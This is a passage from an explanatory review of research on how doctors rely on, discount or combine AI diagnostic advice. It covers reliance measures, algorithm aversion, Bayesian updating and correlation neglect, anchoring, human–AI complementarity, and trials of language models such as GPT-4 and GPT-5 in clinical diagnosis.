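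Doctors might defer more if they knew how their accuracy compared with the AI's. Chen and colleagues gave the prostate radiologists this information at least 30 days later. Each radiologist saw how accurate they had been alone and with the AI's help, and how accurate the AI had been alone, and had to answer a question about the figures. They then read 100 scans with the AI's answer on the screen from the start.

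The feedback made little difference. On the 50 scans that appeared in both rounds, the radiologists with AI were right 65.7% of the time before the feedback and 64.7% after it, while the AI was right 70% of the time. Across all scans, their agreement with the AI rose from 76% to 78%. This small rise is hard to interpret because the radiologists also stopped giving a first answer when they received the feedback, and half the scans were new.

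Other specialties show a similar pattern. In the six studies that Cabitza and colleagues combined, clinicians read knee scans, spinal X-rays, heart tracings and three kinds of endoscopy recording. When the AI contradicted their first answer, they changed it 28% of the time. Cabitza and colleagues call over-reliance "misuse" and under-reliance "disuse".

In all six studies, clinicians who were right when the AI was wrong kept their answer more often than they changed it. In five, the same was true of clinicians who were wrong when the AI was right, although in two of those five the difference could have been due to chance. A radiology experiment whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) likewise found that radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own.

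### Do doctors dislike advice from algorithms?

One explanation for under-reliance is algorithm aversion, a preference for human judgement even when an algorithm does better. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named the phenomenon in *Algorithm Aversion*, which studied how people chose between human and statistical forecasts. People lost confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human forecaster who had made the same mistake, and many avoided the algorithm even after watching it outperform the human. Other researchers have found algorithm appreciation, in which people follow advice more readily when it comes from an algorithm than from a person.

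A low RAIR alone doesn't show aversion to AI. People often give too little weight to advice from other people, so a dermatologist who ignores an AI system's right answer might also have ignored it from a colleague. Testing for aversion requires comparing how doctors respond to identical advice when it is labelled as coming from an AI or from a person, as Gaube and colleagues did with the chest X-rays.

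Radiologists in that experiment rated the advice as lower in quality if they thought it came from an AI system, while the other doctors made no clear distinction. But the label had no detectable effect on the accuracy of either group's diagnoses. Gaube and colleagues suggest that the difference in the radiologists' ratings may have been too small to affect a diagnosis.

The experiment couldn't show whether doctors turn against an algorithm after seeing it fail, because participants didn't learn which suggestions were wrong. In the prostate experiment, radiologists learned that the AI had been wrong about almost a third of the patients, and they didn't agree with it any less afterwards. This is only a hint, because the same feedback also showed them how the AI's accuracy compared with their own, which gave many of them a reason to trust it more.

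Outside medicine, people are averse to AI in some situations and prefer it in others. *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, a 2025 meta-analysis, combined more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants, according to MIT Sloan. Jackson Lu, one of the researchers, explains in MIT's *How we really judge AI* that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human and see no need for personal treatment, and that otherwise they prefer the human. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) analysed two decades of experiments on consumers and found a small average aversion of 0.21 standard deviations. Responses varied with the setting and with how researchers described the AI.

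These meta-analyses mainly concern which source people prefer. A patient choosing between a human and an AI diagnosis of a mole faces a different decision from a dermatologist who has already judged the mole and must decide whether to reconsider. For the dermatologist's decision, the evidence from doctors fits a simpler account than either aversion or appreciation, in which doctors tend to keep an answer they have already given and are open to suggestion from a machine or a colleague when they haven't yet given one.

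### What tips the balance

Whether over-reliance or under-reliance looks like the bigger problem can depend on how many wrong suggestions an experiment includes. The doctor in the 100 invented cases missed 8 right answers by rejecting advice and lost 3 by accepting it, so under-reliance looked like the bigger problem. Suppose researchers add more AI errors, so that only the AI is right in 10 cases instead of 20, and only the doctor is right in 20 instead of 10. If the doctor treats advice exactly as before, with the same RAIR (60%) and RSR (70%), they miss 4 right answers by rejecting it and lose 6 by accepting it, so over-reliance now looks like the bigger problem.

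This helps to explain why experiments with many planted errors prompt concern about over-reliance. It can't be the whole explanation, because the prostate AI was wrong 31% of the time, about as often as the fake mammography system, and its users still rejected far too much correct advice. The type of answer may also matter. Pesapane's radiologists could follow a wrong suggestion by moving one step along a grading scale, whereas the prostate radiologists had to change a diagnosis from "cancer" to "no cancer" or vice versa. When the prostate radiologists had been right and the AI was wrong, they switched to its answer in only about one case in nine.

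How much doctors gain by deferring to an AI depends on its accuracy relative to theirs, but they don't always defer most to the best systems. Of the six groups that Cabitza and colleagues studied, orthopaedic specialists reading spinal X-rays switched to the AI's answer most often, in 44% of disagreements. Their AI was less accurate than they were on average. Yet their accuracy rose by 9 percentage points, the largest gain of any group, so they must have switched mostly when the AI was right. This may not hold more widely, because only seven doctors took part and they read only 12 images, but it shows that frequent switching is not necessarily over-reliance.

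Doctors are least able to check AI advice in difficult cases. Right advice can help them most in these cases, but wrong advice can also do more harm. In the chest X-ray experiment, wrong advice was especially harmful when the abnormality was behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, where doctors often miss disease. On one of the easier images, most doctors did well whether the advice was right or wrong.

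Whether doctors should follow the AI when they feel unsure depends on how reliable it is in the kinds of cases that make them unsure. Doing so would have helped the participants who read head CT scans, because they tended to reject correct advice when they were uncertain. The doctors who read chest X-rays often accepted wrong advice, but they felt less confident in the resulting diagnoses. Their doubt was a useful warning, and following the AI whenever they felt it would have hurt them.

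The same doctor can follow AI advice too much in some cases and too little in others. Chen and colleagues reproduce a sample feedback page for one of the prostate radiologists, who disagreed with the AI about just 8 of the 75 patients and switched to its answer for 6 of them. Four of those switches corrected a mistake and two introduced one. The accuracy figures on the page imply that one of the two answers the radiologist kept was right and the other was wrong. This radiologist therefore over-relied on the AI twice and under-relied on it once. The average participant switched in only a fifth of disagreements, but telling the whole group to trust the AI more would have been poor advice for this radiologist.

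The right amount of reliance can also differ between cases an AI system flags and cases it doesn't. In the earlier screening example, a doctor should expect most flags to be false alarms and nearly every unflagged result to be correct, since only one of the 892 people without a flag had cancer. The British readers' results show the danger of relying on the absence of a flag. They cleared more of the healthy women whom the AI had wrongly flagged, but they also missed more of the cancers it had not flagged.

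## How do doctors combine their own judgement with the AI's?

A doctor may treat the AI's output as new evidence, as they would a blood test. They may also settle somewhere between the AI's opinion and their own, or pick whichever opinion they trust more. These methods can lead to the same diagnosis for one patient and different diagnoses for the next, so counting how often doctors follow advice doesn't show how they reach their final answer.

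### Bayes' rule as a benchmark

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. If a radiologist puts the chance of cancer at 30%, the odds are 30 ÷ 70, or about 0.43.

The strength of the AI's output is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the AI gives that output for patients with cancer than for patients without it. If the AI flags 80% of X-rays with cancer and 20% of those without, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 4. Bayes' rule then gives the new odds:

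Odds after the advice = odds before the advice × likelihood ratio

The radiologist's odds rise to 0.43 × 4 = 1.71, which is a probability of 1.71 ÷ 2.71, or 63%.

This answer is right only if the AI's evidence is independent of the radiologist's. But both judgements are based on the same X-ray, and the shadow that worried the radiologist may also have caused the AI's flag. If so, a radiologist who multiplies the odds by 4 is counting the shadow twice. Among patients the radiologist gives a 30% chance of cancer after reading the X-ray, the AI might flag 60% of those with cancer and 30% of those without. For these patients a flag has a likelihood ratio of only 2, and the right answer is 46%.

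Researchers can use this arithmetic to work out how much the evidence should change a doctor's judgement, then compare that with how much it actually does. Nobody expects doctors to do the calculation in their heads.

### Two errors in reading chest X-rays

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, made this comparison with 227 professional radiologists. (The Marginal Revolution post mentioned earlier reproduced an abstract of the same experiment, so it isn't separate evidence.) The radiologists read X-rays of past patients from Stanford's hospital system. Depending on the experimental condition, they saw the X-ray alone, with an AI system's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI had used.

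For each possible finding, the radiologists moved a slider to show how likely they thought it was. The researchers used the average judgement of five experienced chest radiologists as the ground truth. Most participants read each patient's case only once, but 68 read the same cases with and without the AI, which let the researchers see how the AI's output changed each radiologist's estimates.

The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, their own estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's, but their average accuracy didn't improve. Seeing the patient's clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%. The AI's predictions reduced errors when they gave a condition a very low probability, but increased errors when the probability was near the middle of the scale.

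To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues used a version of Bayes' rule that gives each source of evidence its own weight:

log(final odds) = d × log(odds from own reading) + b × log(AI's likelihood ratio)

If b and d are both 1, this is ordinary Bayes' rule. The best-fitting version put a weight of 0.88 on the radiologist's own reading and only 0.26 on the AI. It also used the likelihood ratio that would be correct if the AI's evidence were independent of the radiologist's. Versions that allowed for the overlap fitted the data much worse. The radiologists therefore seemed to make two errors: they gave the AI too little weight, and they treated its output as independent of their own reading. Psychologists call the second error correlation neglect.

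In the example above, these errors partly cancel out, because counting the shadow twice raises the estimate too much and underweighting the AI lowers it. With these weights, a radiologist who starts at 30% and sees a flag with a likelihood ratio of 4 ends up at 40%, fairly close to the correct 46%.

In other cases the radiologist changes their estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition and the AI puts one patient's chance at 30%. Taken alone, this is a warning, because it is three times the usual risk. But the radiologist has seen a suspicious shadow and puts the chance at 60%. When a shadow like that is disease, the AI usually gives a higher score, so 30% should be mildly reassuring. Suppose that, among patients whose X-rays look this suspicious, the AI gives such a score to 20% of those with the disease and 40% of those without it. The likelihood ratio is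 then 0.5, and the estimate should fall from 60% to 43%. A radiologist who ignores the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own, and uses the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, instead raises it to 67%.

Underweighting alone could not cause this kind of harm. A radiologist who only underweights the AI's advice adjusts their assessment in the right direction but by too little, which is still better than not adjusting it. The extra errors in the middle of the scale are therefore useful evidence of correlation neglect.

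Agarwal and colleagues estimated that treating the AI's evidence as independent of their own pointed radiologists in the wrong direction in 22.5% of readings, and in those the AI increased the average error by 4 percentage points. In another 25%, it pointed them in the right direction without overshooting, and the error fell by 9.5 points. In the remaining half, where they could overshoot, the error rose by 3 points. These effects almost exactly cancel out, which explains how an AI can influence radiologists without making them more accurate on average.

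The weight of 0.26 exaggerates how much the radiologists underweighted the AI's advice. Someone who knows that the AI has seen the same X-ray should give it less than full weight, because their evidence overlaps. In the example with the flag, the right weight is 0.5, because that turns a likelihood ratio of 4 into 2. When Agarwal and colleagues used likelihood ratios that already allowed for the overlap, the estimated weight on the AI rose to 0.53. Both estimates show underweighting, but the amount depends on how the model handles the overlap.

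The researchers also considered whether radiologists report the higher of the two probabilities, perhaps for fear of being sued over a missed disease. That can't explain why the radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that a condition was absent. Individual results varied widely around the averages, however, and 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI than without it.

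Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these errors, most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI help. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more cases should go to a radiologist with AI help. The experiment can't show whether long experience with one system would teach radiologists to combine the evidence correctly.

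### The same evidence under two labels

In the X-ray experiment, Agarwal and colleagues couldn't directly observe how much the AI's evidence overlapped with a radiologist's, so they had to estimate it. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, avoided this problem by specifying the evidence themselves. They asked 372 primary care physicians in Denmark to judge written cases of suspected urinary tract infection. The physicians estimated the chance of infection from the patient's symptoms and background, saw a positive or negative result, and then estimated it again.

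Some physicians got the result from a hypothetical AI tool that used the patient's records, and others got it from a dipstick, a familiar test strip that detects signs of white blood cells in urine. The researchers gave both a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 60%. The likelihood ratio was therefore 80 ÷ 40 = 2 for a positive result and 20 ÷ 60 = 1/3 for a negative one. The negative result is stronger evidence because it divides the odds by 3, while a positive result only doubles them.

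Physicians changed their estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points after a dipstick result, and by 41% less after an AI result. The table applies Huang and colleagues' estimated weights to a patient whose chance of infection is 50% before the result.

| | Bayes' rule | After dipstick result | After AI result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 67% | 68% | 65% |
| Negative | 25% | 23% | 35% |

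The physicians used the dipstick almost perfectly, so their trouble with the AI doesn't reflect a general inability to handle probabilities. They treated positive and negative AI results as about equally strong. Huang and colleagues suggest that doctors learn in training that a negative dipstick is good at ruling out infection, but have no such rule for a new AI tool. Telling them the tool's sensitivity and specificity wasn't enough to replace that training. Physicians who had planned to prescribe antibiotics were also 15 percentage points less likely to change their minds after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick.

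Physicians gave the AI partial weight on average, but this average combines two groups that behaved very differently. About a third of the physicians who saw AI results (34%) barely changed their estimates in most cases, compared with 7% of those who saw dipstick results. The rest of those who saw AI results responded to positive ones as strongly as others did to positive dipsticks. When the physicians who gave the AI almost no weight explained their reasoning, they tended to mention scepticism about the tool or its lack of transparency.

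The 41% gap can't be attributed to aversion to AI alone, because the AI tool was also new to the physicians and the dipstick wasn't. They might have resisted an unfamiliar laboratory test just as much. The AI tool also used past diagnoses and prescriptions, some of which were listed in the written cases, so its evidence may have overlapped more than the dipstick's with what physicians already knew. A careful physician might have discounted it for that reason.

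But a later part of the experiment suggests that few physicians make this kind of adjustment. In this part, physicians saw an AI result and a dipstick result together, and the two always agreed. The researchers told half of the physicians, on every decision screen, that the AI had already used the dipstick result, so the dipstick added little new information. By Bayes' rule, these physicians should have changed their estimates by 7.3 percentage points less than the others. The actual difference was close to zero, and the researchers could rule out a reduction of more than 3 points.

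Fewer than 30% of the physicians said they could read more from the dipstick than the AI had, and leaving them out of the analysis didn't change the result. This is stronger evidence of correlation neglect than the X-ray experiment, because the researchers told the physicians about the overlap, whereas in the X-ray experiment they inferred it. Together, the two experiments make it likely that doctors will count evidence twice when an AI tool reuses information they have already seen.

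### Averaging and anchoring

A simpler way for a doctor to combine two opinions is to settle on a number between them. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues studied this in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026). They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. The experts judged 20 images alone, and again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. For half of the images, a timer limited them to ten seconds.

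Rosbach and colleagues modelled each final estimate as a weighted average of the expert's earlier estimate and the AI's, with weights of 0.55 and 0.44 respectively. The AI's weight was 0.41 without a timer and 0.48 with one. The researchers interpret the pull towards the AI as anchoring and conclude that time pressure strengthens it.

A pull towards the AI isn't necessarily a bias, though, because averaging two estimates of a quantity, such as a percentage of cells, can be the right way to combine them under Bayes' rule. If the estimates are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the best guess is usually halfway between them. If one tends to be off by twice as much as the other, it should get about a fifth of the weight. The experts' average error fell with the AI's help, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the timer and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

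Giving the AI a similar weight every time is a problem because it was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. Experts moved towards the AI's estimate even when it was further from the truth than their own, although it influenced them less in those cases.

Rosbach and colleagues counted harmful changes using a threshold of 25% tumour cells, which matters for some genetic tests. In 38 of the 560 decisions made with AI (7%), experts moved from the right side of the threshold to the wrong side, where the AI's estimate also was. They made the opposite change in 29. So although the AI brought estimates closer to the truth on average, experts who followed it across the threshold were wrong slightly more often than right. The 7% is a share of all decisions, including those where the AI was right, so it understates how often experts gave up a right answer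 when the AI was wrong.

Time pressure didn't make these harmful changes more common, with 19 in each condition, but it seems to have made them worse. The average error in these cases was 28 points with the timer and 19 points without it.

The weight of 0.44 probably exaggerates the AI's influence, because no control group estimated the percentages twice without AI. If an expert's first estimate was far too high by chance, the second would probably be lower and closer to the truth even if the expert ignored the AI. The AI's estimate would often be closer to the truth too, so a statistical model would wrongly attribute the change to the AI. This could also explain part of the increase under time pressure, since hurried first estimates are less reliable.

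### Listening to doctors think

Another way to study how doctors combine opinions is to ask them to describe their reasoning as they go. Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues did this in *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* with 68 novices (medical students and doctors in their first year of practice) and 12 experienced radiologists. They looked at lung scans for signs of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or COPD. The participants judged the first of three cases from the scan alone. In the other two, they also saw measurements taken from the scan and an AI's recommended diagnosis. One recommendation was right and the other was wrong, but the scan and the measurements always pointed to the right answer.

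In the main group of 47 novices, 77% were right with the scan alone, 90% with a correct AI recommendation and 55% with an incorrect one. Jussupow and colleagues trace many of the errors to how participants monitored their own reasoning and the AI's. A doctor can consider how capable they and the AI are in general, or check whether the scan supports each one's answer. Participants who considered only general ability often stopped looking at the scan.

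One novice correctly concluded that a patient had COPD, then noticed that the AI's answer was different. She considered how accurate the tool was, decided that she wasn't an expert and switched to the wrong answer without checking the scan again. Afterwards she recalled wondering, "who's right now, me or the tool?" Other participants dismissed the AI just as quickly.

Some participants did return to the evidence but reviewed it selectively. They might recheck the features behind their own diagnosis without asking why the AI disagreed, or look for ways to make the AI's answer fit. One participant saw clear signs of COPD, but when the AI recommended "NO COPD", he settled on emphysema, a form of lung damage that is often part of COPD. This compromise resembles averaging, but with diagnoses instead of numbers.

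Another participant rejected wrong advice after deciding that a single odd measurement had misled the AI. In fact, the researchers had written the advice themselves. The participant reached the right diagnosis this time, but the same reasoning could have led them to reject good advice. The most careful participants reviewed both their own reasoning and the AI's before deciding.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to how well they reasoned. Those who explained the AI's answer away were about as confident as those who considered both sides carefully (averages of 3.34 and 3.30 in the researchers' survey).

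These accounts show differences that reliance measures miss. A doctor who ignores the AI, one who invents a reason to reject it and one who carefully checks the scan may all keep the same right answer, and each would get full credit for self-reliance (RSR). But people can't always report what influenced them, and having to speak may make them reason more deliberately than they would in a busy clinic. Participants also received wrong advice half of the time after being told that the AI was 90% accurate, so the mix of patterns may be different with a real tool.

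### Inferring hidden reliance

Even without first answers, researchers can estimate how much doctors relied on the AI if they know how those doctors answer similar cases alone.

In the 100 invented cases from earlier, our doctor agreed with the AI in 85 after seeing its advice. Suppose we never saw the doctor's first answers, but knew from other sessions that this doctor and the AI agree on 70% of such cases without advice. We would then expect 30 disagreements, but we see only 15. The advice must have made the doctor switch to the AI's answer in the other 15, which implies a switch rate of 15 out of 30, or 50%. This matches the rate we calculated from the first answers, but only because the 70% figure was correct for these cases. If they were harder than the cases in the other sessions, the estimate would be wrong.

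In more detailed models, reliance on the AI varies from case to case, usually with the person's confidence. *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025) treats the final decision as a choice between the person's own judgement and the AI's recommendation, with a threshold for switching between them. It estimates people's confidence from the task and their personal traits. *Decoding AI's Nudge* (2024) covers people who see the AI's recommendation immediately, see it later, or see only which features of the case most influenced the AI. Its model treats each decision separately, so it can't represent someone who stops trusting an AI after a bad mistake.

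An experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) gives good reason to include confidence in these models. People rated their confidence on a five-point scale before they saw the AI's answer. Each extra point lowered the odds that they would adopt that answer by 42%, after allowing for whether they and the AI were right. For example, one more point of confidence would reduce a 50% chance of adopting the AI's answer to 37%.

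The relationship between doctors' confidence and their reliance on AI depends on when researchers measure confidence. Rosbach and colleagues found that pathology experts who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied slightly less on the AI, while those who were more confident after seeing the AI's estimate had relied on it more. The AI also raised their average confidence. A model that uses confidence in the final answer in place of confidence in the first could therefore wrongly predict that doctors who start out more confident rely more on the AI.

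*An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task* describes a favourable setting for this approach. Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers asked 132 people online to identify everyday objects in distorted pictures, sometimes with an AI's answer on the screen. Everyone saw the same 256 pictures, but different people had the AI's help on different pictures, so the researchers could compare answers to the same picture with and without help.

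People used the AI's advice well, and were almost as accurate as if they had always known whether to believe themselves or the AI. They improved even with an AI that was less accurate than they were. When they weren't confident in an answer, they still didn't just copy the AI, which was sensible because it also did badly on those pictures. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues point out that people are experts at recognising everyday objects, and that participants learned the right answer after every picture. Doctors rarely get such quick and complete feedback, so a model fitted to this experiment may not describe them.

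### Which data would separate these accounts?

Most experiments record only a yes-or-no diagnosis, which reveals little about how doctors combine their own judgement with the AI's. A radiologist who switches from "no cancer" to "cancer" may have updated by Bayes' rule, averaged the two probabilities or deferred to the AI entirely. Recording the doctor's probability estimates before and after the advice reveals much more, especially in cases where these three methods would give different results.

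The table uses the earlier example of a radiologist who puts the chance of disease at 60%, when 10% of all patients have it. It shows what the radiologist's final estimate would be if the AI gave a score of 30%, or the same 60%.

| How the radiologist combines the two | AI gives 30% | AI gives 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Treats the AI as independent and gives it full weight | 85% | 95% |
| Treats it as independent, with the weights from the X-ray experiment | 67% | 74% |
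| Takes a simple average | 45% | 60% |
| Chooses one or the other | 30% or 60% | 60% |

When the AI gives 30%, and this is above the average risk but below the doctor's own estimate, correlation neglect raises the doctor's estimate and averaging lowers it. Such cases can help distinguish the two, which is useful because averaging could also explain some of the evidence for correlation neglect. In the X-ray experiment, radiologists tended to raise their estimates when the AI's score was between 20% and 60%, although by Bayes' rule they should have lowered them. Averaging would also have raised their estimates if they had started below the AI's score. The 68 radiologists who read the same patients with and without AI may already have provided enough cases to settle the question.

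Cases where the doctor and the AI agree are also informative, even though RAIR and RSR leave them out. If both estimate a probability of 60% and the doctor's estimate then rises, the doctor isn't averaging the two. Whether it should rise depends on how much evidence the AI has that the doctor lacks, so researchers need to vary how much their evidence overlaps and tell doctors about the overlap, as Huang and colleagues did.

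Researchers should look at individual answers as well as averages. As with weight of advice, an average can hide a split between doctors who adopt the AI's figure and those who ignore it. The Danish results suggest this split is a real possibility.

To isolate anchoring, an experiment must give doctors advice they know is worthless. Under Bayes' rule, they shouldn't change their estimates at all, so any consistent shift towards the advised number would be a bias. Jussupow and colleagues cite earlier psychological experiments in which advice influenced people even when they knew it was unreasonable, but the pathology experiment couldn't test this because its AI was often right. An experiment to isolate anchoring would also need a control group that judges the same cases twice without advice.

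## When does a doctor with AI do better than either alone?

A doctor can be more accurate with AI than without it, but still less accurate than the AI alone. Researchers call the result augmentation if the doctor with AI does better than the doctor alone, and complementarity (synergy in some papers) if the doctor with AI also does better than the AI alone. In the 100 invented cases, the doctor got 70 right alone and 79 with the AI, which is augmentation. The AI alone got 80 right, so there was no complementarity.

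The right baseline depends on the hospital's options. If the law requires a doctor to make every diagnosis, augmentation (doctors doing better with the AI than without it) is a good enough reason to buy the software. If the AI could work alone, accuracy would be a reason to involve a doctor only with complementarity (the two together doing better than either alone).

### The break-even condition

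If the doctor always keeps an answer that the AI agrees with, the pair's score can differ from the AI's only because of cases where the two disagree. The pair gains one case on the AI each time the doctor keeps a right answer when the AI is wrong, and loses one each time the doctor rejects a correct suggestion.

Pair's score − AI's score = AI errors corrected − good suggestions refused

When the AI is more accurate than the doctor, the pair beats the AI only if the doctor corrects its errors more often than they reject its good suggestions. In the 100 cases, the doctor corrected 7 errors and rejected 8 good suggestions, so the pair got one fewer case right than the AI alone. If the doctor had accepted two more of those suggestions, the pair would have done better than either alone.

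The same condition can be written with the two reliance measures:

RSR × cases where only the doctor was right > (1 − RAIR) × cases where only the AI was right

A better AI makes this condition harder to meet. Suppose a new version gets 90 of the 100 cases right, so that only the AI is right in 25 cases and only the doctor is right in 5. A doctor with the same RAIR (60%) and RSR (70%) now corrects 3.5 of the AI's errors on average and refuses 10 good suggestions. The pair's score rises from 79 to 83.5, but it is now 6.5 cases below the AI's score, compared with 1 case before. To match the AI's score with the same RSR, the doctor would have to accept 86% of the good suggestions.

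Dermatologists also did better with AI than alone, but not as well as the AI by itself. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians multiple-choice questions about skin disease. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw the answer of a language model called CORA, with passages from its sources, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. CORA's own accuracy, calculated from the published counts, was 87.5%.

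The physicians corrected 31 of CORA's errors but rejected 61 of its correct suggestions, which left them 30 answers behind CORA. They lost another 6 by abandoning right answers that CORA had agreed with, which the simple formula assumes never happens. Their RAIR and RSR were both about 64%, close to our invented doctor's, but they fell further behind than that doctor did because CORA alone was right 171 times and the physician alone 48 times.

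The physicians also rated whether each source supported CORA's answer. When they saw no support, they corrected 23 errors and rejected 33 good suggestions. Unsupported answers were wrong more often, so the physicians had reason to be suspicious. But when they saw no support and only one of the two was right, it was CORA twice as often as the physician.

Counting cases treats all errors as equally harmful. If each AI error that our doctor corrected would have done 15% more harm than each refusal of a correct suggestion did, the pair would do less harm than the AI alone, despite getting one more case wrong. A hospital might reasonably keep a doctor who slightly lowers average accuracy but catches the AI's most dangerous mistakes.

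### Why the two must make different mistakes

A doctor can correct an AI's errors only if the doctor gets some of those cases right. Our doctor was right in 10 of the AI's 20 wrong cases. If the doctor had been wrong in all 20, the two together would have scored 80 instead of 90, even with perfect judgement about whom to believe.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, studied how much these differences help when answers are combined. They collected answers from people and from several image-recognition networks on 4,800 distorted pictures of everyday things. Some pictures were hard for nearly all the people but few of the networks, and others were the reverse. The researchers then built a statistical model that combined two answers, whether from a person and a network, two people, or two networks. The model took account of how confident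 each partner was and how closely their judgements were correlated.

In a simplified form of the model, each partner has a strength, *a*, which measures how clearly that partner separates the right label from wrong ones. If ρ is the correlation between a human (H) and a machine (M), the strength of the combination, *r*, is given by:

r² = (a_H² + a_M² − 2ρ × a_H × a_M) ÷ (1 − ρ²)

Steyvers and colleagues estimated a correlation of about 0.4 between people and networks, and about 0.7 between two people or two networks. If each partner has a strength of 1 alone, a person paired with a network has a strength of 1.20, compared with 1.08 for two people or two networks. A person and a network can therefore make a better team than two equally good networks, because they're less likely to be misled by the same picture.

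But the person must be reasonably strong as well as different from the machine. With these correlations, a person must be nearly 80% as strong as the machine to add more than a second machine would, and at 40% the person adds nothing. Steyvers and colleagues found that the same limit applies to machines, since adding a weak network to one person did not always do better than adding a second person.

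These results show how much a formula can gain by combining two separate answers, but a doctor who sees the advice may not gain as much. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows mathematically that an ideal user of Bayes' rule never does worse with an AI's advice than without it, though the gain shrinks as the AI's information overlaps more with the user's own. So when advice makes people worse on average, the cause is how they use it.

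How much of the available gain do people get? *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) calculates this for three tasks from the work of Bansal and colleagues, whose law-school questions came up earlier. The other two tasks involved judging the sentiment of a text. On all three, people with AI beat both people alone and the AI alone. They achieved 38% and 36% of the possible improvement over the better partner on the sentiment tasks, and 21% on the law questions. (Our doctor achieved −10%, having lost one case out of a possible gain of ten.)

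People with the AI's advice did worse than people without it on all 23 items that the AI got wrong. Complementarity came from larger gains on the items the AI got right, rather than from people catching its errors. According to the analysis, the result for the law questions might not hold for a new set of similar questions.

### What 106 experiments found

Bansal's results are unusual. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare tasks with different scoring systems, the paper expressed each difference in performance in standard deviations (Hedges' *g*).

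On average, people with AI did better than people alone (augmentation) but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, so the experiments did not show complementarity. The first effect was medium to large, at 0.64, and the second was small, at 0.23. The figure of 0.64 may be too high, because the researchers found signs that experiments showing augmentation were more likely to be published.

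The average of −0.23 hides a reversal:

| Better partner when working alone | Pair compared with that partner |
|---|---|
| Human | +0.46 |
| AI | −0.54 |

Two experiments in one paper used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was 73% accurate in both. On pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with AI. On fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with AI. The AI improved people's accuracy more on the reviews, by 14 percentage points against 9, but people with AI did better than both people alone and the AI alone only on the bird pictures.

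Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust themselves. This is plausible, but some of the reversal would occur even if it were false, because people tend to keep their own answers. Someone who ignored the AI completely would exactly match the better partner if the human was better, and fall short if the AI was. This tendency can't explain the gain of 0.46, however, because people can beat their own unaided score only by accepting more good suggestions than bad ones.

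The type of task also mattered. The pair did worse than the better partner by 0.27 when people chose from a fixed set of options, but better by 0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image. The 0.19 gain is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two types of task is statistically significant. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference, and neither did the type of participant.

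The results varied greatly between experiments, so −0.23 is a poor prediction for any particular hospital. Most of the experiments also predate the use of language models in diagnosis.

### Language models and written cases

In the best-known early trial, run in late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American physicians up to six difficult cases based on real patients (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). All the physicians could use their normal reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders, who didn't know which physicians had GPT-4, awarded points for the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

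Doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial couldn't rule out a modest benefit to doctors, but it showed that they weren't getting most of the improvement GPT-4 could have given them.

Goh and colleagues suggested that the doctors might have written poor prompts, since the researchers had refined their own before testing the model alone. The doctors might also have stuck to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions. As Sánchez points out, the trial tested none of these explanations.

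In response, Everett and colleagues designed the trial described earlier, which had AI-first and human-first orders. They used the same cases and scoring system, but doctors could paste in the case without having to write a prompt. This time, doctors did better with the model. The model alone still had the highest average score, but its lead wasn't statistically significant. The comparison used only 30 graded answers from the model, so it could have missed a real difference.

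A stronger model widened the gap. In Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues' *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (2026), 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, diagnosed complex cases with or without suggestions from GPT-5. An answer counted as right if the participant's top three diagnoses included the correct one.

The table puts these trials beside the dermatology experiment. The scoring differs from row to row, so the comparisons that matter are within rows.

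| | Doctors without the model | Doctors with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, GPT-4 | 75% | 82% (human-first), 85% (AI-first) | 87% or 90%* |
| Bentegeac and colleagues, GPT-5 | 37% | 58% | 77% |
| Chanda and colleagues, Llama 4 with sources | 71% | 83% | 88% |

*The paper gives 90% in its abstract and 87% in its results.

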